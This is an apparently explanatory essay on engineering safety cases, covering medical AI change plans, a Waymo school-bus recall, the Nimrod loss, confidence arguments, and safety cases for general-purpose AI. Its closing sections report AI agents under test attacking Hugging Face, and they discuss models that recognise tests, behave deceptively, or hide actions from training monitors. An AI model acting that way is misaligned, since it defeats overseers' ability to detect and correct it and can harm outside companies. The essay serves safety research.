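The safety case must now support the claim that any model that passes the procedure meets its requirements, rather than just one model, so the procedure has to be good enough to stop an inadequate version. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an inadequate model, and the manufacturer tests ten inadequate versions over the years, there is about a 40% chance that at least one reaches patients. Reusing the same scans increases this risk, because developers gradually learn which changes score well on them.

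The limits should also be fixed rather than set relative to the previous version. If a plan allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity from 93% to 88% without breaking any rule, a gradual decline much like practical drift.

Other countries may also adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. It is less clear how well advance approval suits generative AI, because the possible changes in its behaviour are harder to list. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper asking for views on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

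### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it, close to children getting off. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the investigation that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened in October.

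In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release did not change this feature, but made it unsafe by changing how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

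Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and in October its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. It finished eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

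The recall report doesn't set out the safety argument for the August release, so readers can't tell which claim in that argument failed. Waymo's claims about the fix are easier to compare with what happened. Waymo wrote that it had successfully validated the fix before installing it, and in December it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

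But the cars kept passing school buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 23 cases by late January, some of them after the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

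The fix may have corrected the fault it targeted but left other causes in place. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Tests of the new software alone could not have revealed this human error, so the safety case also needed an indicator for how often remote assistants give wrong answers.

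Waymo could also have narrowed the conditions of use while it looked for the remaining causes. The Austin school district asked it to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo declined. It did restrict operation after two other faults in 2026. According to NHTSA, it tightened its cars' weather limits when they risked driving into flooded roads, and restricted freeway driving when they risked entering closed construction zones on freeways.

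The disagreement is partly about the risk acceptance criterion. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that Waymo said it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, so Waymo may well meet a comparative criterion. The district applied the law, under which every pass is a violation.

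Either claim can be tested only if Waymo publishes how many stopped school buses its cars encounter, as well as the number of violations. If its cars had encountered 50,000 since March without passing one, the company could claim with 95% confidence that they pass fewer than about one in 17,000. An absence of citations is weaker evidence, because a car that passes a bus gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

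## How far can a finished safety case be trusted?

A developer who chooses good measures, tests thoroughly and plans for change can still write a misleading safety case. Critics worry that a persuasive document makes people stop looking for faults.

### Authors who look for support

Nancy Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants them to look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

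Even an honest engineer can introduce this bias. Suppose a pedestrian detector passes four of five test drives at dusk. An engineer looks into the fifth, finds that the camera was loose and discards the result. She may be right, but she never checks the camera on the four drives that went well.

One way to handle these doubts is to write them into the safety case as defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the step between them. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only give a reason to doubt it.

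Suppose a safety case claims that the test images represent the operating environment, a city where the car will drive all year. The detector missed 4% of pedestrians in those images, and the limit is a 5% miss rate. A reviewer notices that nobody collected images between December and February. This gap rebuts the claim that the images represent the operating environment, but it only undercuts the claim that the detector meets its limit, because the detector may work just as well in winter. Nobody has measured its winter miss rate. If a quarter of all encounters happen in winter and the 4% rate holds for the rest of the year, the detector can miss up to 8% of pedestrians in winter and still meet the limit overall.

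The developers can collect winter images or exclude winter from the operational design domain (ODD). Either answer raises new doubts, because the winter they record may be mild, and a ban from December to February doesn't cover snow in March. Recording the defeater and the answer lets later readers judge whether the answer was good enough.

But an author who wants to support the claim can also pick doubts that are easy to answer. Thirty resolved defeaters look thorough even if the missing winter isn't among them. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that engineers also develop a counter case, an argument that tries to refute the claim. They held two workshops where defence officials and outside experts discussed possible defeaters for the group's own templates.

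### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, which the Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The Review found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented its work as finished although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The Review concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

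Independent assessment is the usual answer to this problem, and UL 4600 requires it. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and the Review found that QinetiQ had endorsed the work without checking it properly. An assessor's signature is therefore weak evidence unless readers can see what the assessor checked. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) want reviewers to verify selected evidence themselves, for example by repeating tests. They acknowledge that inadequate safety cases may still pass, because the review depends on judgement and regulators may rely on the industry for information.

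In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. They want developers to start the safety case at the beginning of development. If engineers see on a drawing that a fuel pipe is too close to a hot duct, they can move the pipe. If they discover the problem only after the aircraft has flown for decades, the repair costs far more, so they have a stronger motive to decide that the risk is small.

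Some researchers want decision-makers to review the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases, which their proponents designed to replace safety cases. Their rejection is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that reviewers would find fewer faults by reading both than by reading the safety case alone.

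### Putting a number on confidence

Reviewers can use separate confidence arguments, such as those AMLAS attaches at assurance claim points, to see where to look for weak evidence. Some researchers go further and quantify confidence in the top claim, for example with subjective logic.

Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, found little evidence that the confidence figures these techniques produce are trustworthy. Proponents usually presented an example in which their technique gave a plausible result, instead of testing it in an experiment or on past projects. Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques can give implausible results in other cases.

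Averaging or multiplying the confidence in each sub-claim can give a misleading figure for the whole safety case. Suppose a safety case for a car has ten sub-claims, and engineers have 99% confidence in nine of them but only 10% confidence in the tenth, which is that the brakes work. The average is about 90%, even though the car probably can't stop. Multiplying the figures avoids this problem but creates another. If an author splits one claim into 100 smaller ones and assigns each a confidence of 99%, the product is about 37%, even if nobody has found a new reason for doubt.

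Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, puts the logic of the argument before the numbers. Bloomfield and colleagues used it for their templates. Authors build the argument from five standard steps:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one claim for each season.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one, such as a simulator instead of a car.
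- Concretion makes a vague claim more precise.
- Calculation or proof derives a value.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test result or another piece of evidence.

Each step in the argument needs a side claim to justify it. For example, if a claim about the whole year is split into claims about spring, summer and autumn, the side claim is that these three seasons cover the year, and a reader can see that this is false because winter is missing. The people writing the safety case then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, until they judge that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

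Assurance 2.0 still relies on judgement. Safety case authors using the templates may start with a level of confidence in a claim and adjust it for each doubt, but Bloomfield and colleagues call the rules for doing so "very much a research topic". In many situations, Bloomfield and colleagues expect engineers to judge that the remaining doubts aren't significant. This avoids false precision, but leaves engineers without a calculation to settle disagreements about a doubt.

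### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases but report little empirical evidence that they work. They cite 2017 research by Rinehart and colleagues reporting that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Such opinions are weak evidence. The people who worked on the Nimrod also thought it was safe, and engineers who remember the hazards they found while writing a safety case can't count the ones they missed.

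It is hard to tell from accident figures whether safety cases work, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose an industry averages four a decade. If safety cases halved that rate, it would expect two in the next decade, but it would have a 24% chance of two or fewer even if they had no effect. Regulators also tend to introduce safety cases together with other changes, such as more inspections, so a real fall could have several causes.

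Researchers could more easily test whether safety cases help reviewers find faults. They could plant 20 faults in a design, give one group of reviewers the safety case and another group the same evidence without the argument, and count the faults each group finds. This experiment would not show whether the developers would correct the faults.

Lee and colleagues reviewed safety cases in 112 studies, most of them about AI, and found three recurring weaknesses. Researchers often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. Many didn't say how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most 11 of the studies (10%) connected claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment. These findings come from published research, so they may not hold for the confidential safety cases that companies give to regulators. They also don't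 show whether better-constructed safety cases lead to fewer accidents.

Publishing the evidence can help outsiders find faults. Without the results that SMIRK's developers released, outsiders couldn't see how often the simulated braking system missed the construction worker. A company that keeps its safety case confidential doesn't get the same scrutiny.

### Models without a fixed task

Users can ask a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, to do almost anything. This makes its performance much harder to connect to harm than that of a component built for one task.

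| Part of the argument | Pedestrian detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Roads, weather and light in the ODD | Open-ended requests, often with access to other software |
| Correct answer | A label on each image | Often none that experts agree on |
| Measure | Misses per encounter | Capability scores, agreement with people, alarms raised |
| From error to hazard | The car fails to brake | Depends on what the user or the software does next |
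| From hazard to harm | Speed, braking distance and injury data | Often no comparable data |

Developers of a general-purpose model can't use Pai's formula for the probability of failure. They don't know p(x), the probability of each input, and it changes whenever users find a new use for the model. For many requests, they also can't define e(x), which records whether the model is wrong. For example, two lawyers may disagree about what belongs in a contract summary, so a tester can't simply mark the model's summary right or wrong.

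### Limiting what the model can do

Buhl and colleagues propose that early safety cases set a limit on capability rather than on errors. In their sketch, the probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 10⁻⁷ per year. The developers then make an "inability argument" that the model isn't capable of causing such harm. Experts set red lines for dangerous capabilities, and testers check that the model stays below them. The developers leave a margin for further training and for a year of better prompts and tools. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developers need a new safety case.

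The sketch doesn't derive the red lines from the target, and Buhl and colleagues don't claim that the sketch would be sufficient for a real model. The gap between the red lines and the target is large. Suppose ten groups a year try to cause an event of this size, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success. If the model doubles that chance, it adds 0.01 events a year, which is 100,000 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the model could raise each group's chance by no more than one in 100 million, an effect too small for any study with human volunteers to measure.

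Buhl and colleagues expect inability arguments, which claim that a model isn't capable of causing harm, to stop working as models improve. Developers would then have to argue that safeguards prevent harm, that the model reliably doesn't use its capabilities to cause harm, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. The paper reports no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments. Testing also becomes less informative if a model recognises tests and behaves differently during them, which a fixed pedestrian detector can't do. Buhl and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers not to rely on these safety cases until the methods are more robust.

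Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. In their example, they argue that developers control two hazards: deceptive behaviour by the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The supporting evidence includes filtered training data and monitoring after release. But the results are placeholders, such as an "X%" decrease in harmful outputs, and the example doesn't establish how large X has to be. If a model gives dangerous help in 1,000 conversations a year, a 90% decrease still leaves 100, and the harm depends on who receives those answers.

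### Comparing the model with people

Lee and colleagues compare a system with the one it replaces because there is no correct answer to check its output against. The claim is that the new system is at least as safe on several indirect measures: how consistent its answers are, how well it performs controlled tasks, and how well it holds up when people or other AI systems try to make it fail.

Lee and colleagues apply this to a government system for evaluating tenders, in which GPT-4o replaces one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human and the model were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases, compared with 3.0% for two humans. They conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

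Consistency doesn't show that the decisions are correct, though. If the human and the model both favour suppliers who write well, they will agree more often and may choose worse suppliers. In their review, Lee and colleagues criticise comparisons with baselines of unknown quality, but in their case study they accept the human process because procurement policy already accepts it. They don't report how often two humans choose the wrong supplier or what a wrong choice costs.

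The test is also too small to show a difference. If each tender counts as one result, the gap between 2.8% and 3.0% amounts to less than half a tender. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3.5 percentage points in the model's favour to 3.1 points against it.

Lee and colleagues also check the result against a limit of 5%, but they use the same symbol for the difference between the two rates and for the 2.8% itself, so it is unclear which one the limit applies to. If it applies to the rate, a system with a rate of 4.9% would pass, although it would be clearly less consistent than two humans. If it applies to the difference, a rate of 7.9% would pass.

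### Safety cases for training

Some risks arise before a model reaches customers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. They don't cover deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledging how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

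They recommend controls on the training process:

- Developers avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
- Isolated environments, called sandboxes, keep agents away from outside systems.
- A live monitor with high recall detects misaligned actions, and an alert system can pause the training run.
- Tamper-proof records let investigators see what the agents did.

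Recall is the share of misaligned actions that the monitor detects. To measure it, developers also need to know how many it missed. They can test the monitor on planted examples, but a model may misbehave in ways that nobody thought to include. Even if developers measured recall accurately, they still wouldn't know how much harm the missed actions could cause. If agents attempt 10,000 misaligned actions and the monitor detects 99% of them, it misses 100. Those 100 may be harmless shortcuts, or one may be an attack on another company. The safety case would also have to show that a pause would come in time to prevent harm.

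By November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company concludes from the Hugging Face attack that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone, so it combines several layers of protection and trains its frontier models without live internet access. The attack is a defeater for any claim that a sandbox alone contains such agents. An argument based on several layers needs evidence of how often they fail together, since a model capable enough to escape a sandbox may also be better at hiding its actions from a monitor.

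Developers can restore some of the missing links by narrowing what a model is used for, which Buhl and colleagues suggest as an option for more capable models. A hospital might use a general-purpose model only to copy drug doses from referral letters into a form. Each dose has a correct answer, and the hospital knows what kinds of letter it receives. If the model copies 15,000 doses from a representative sample of letters without an error, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the model gets fewer than one in 5,000 wrong. Clinicians can then estimate how many wrong doses would reach a patient and how much harm they would cause.
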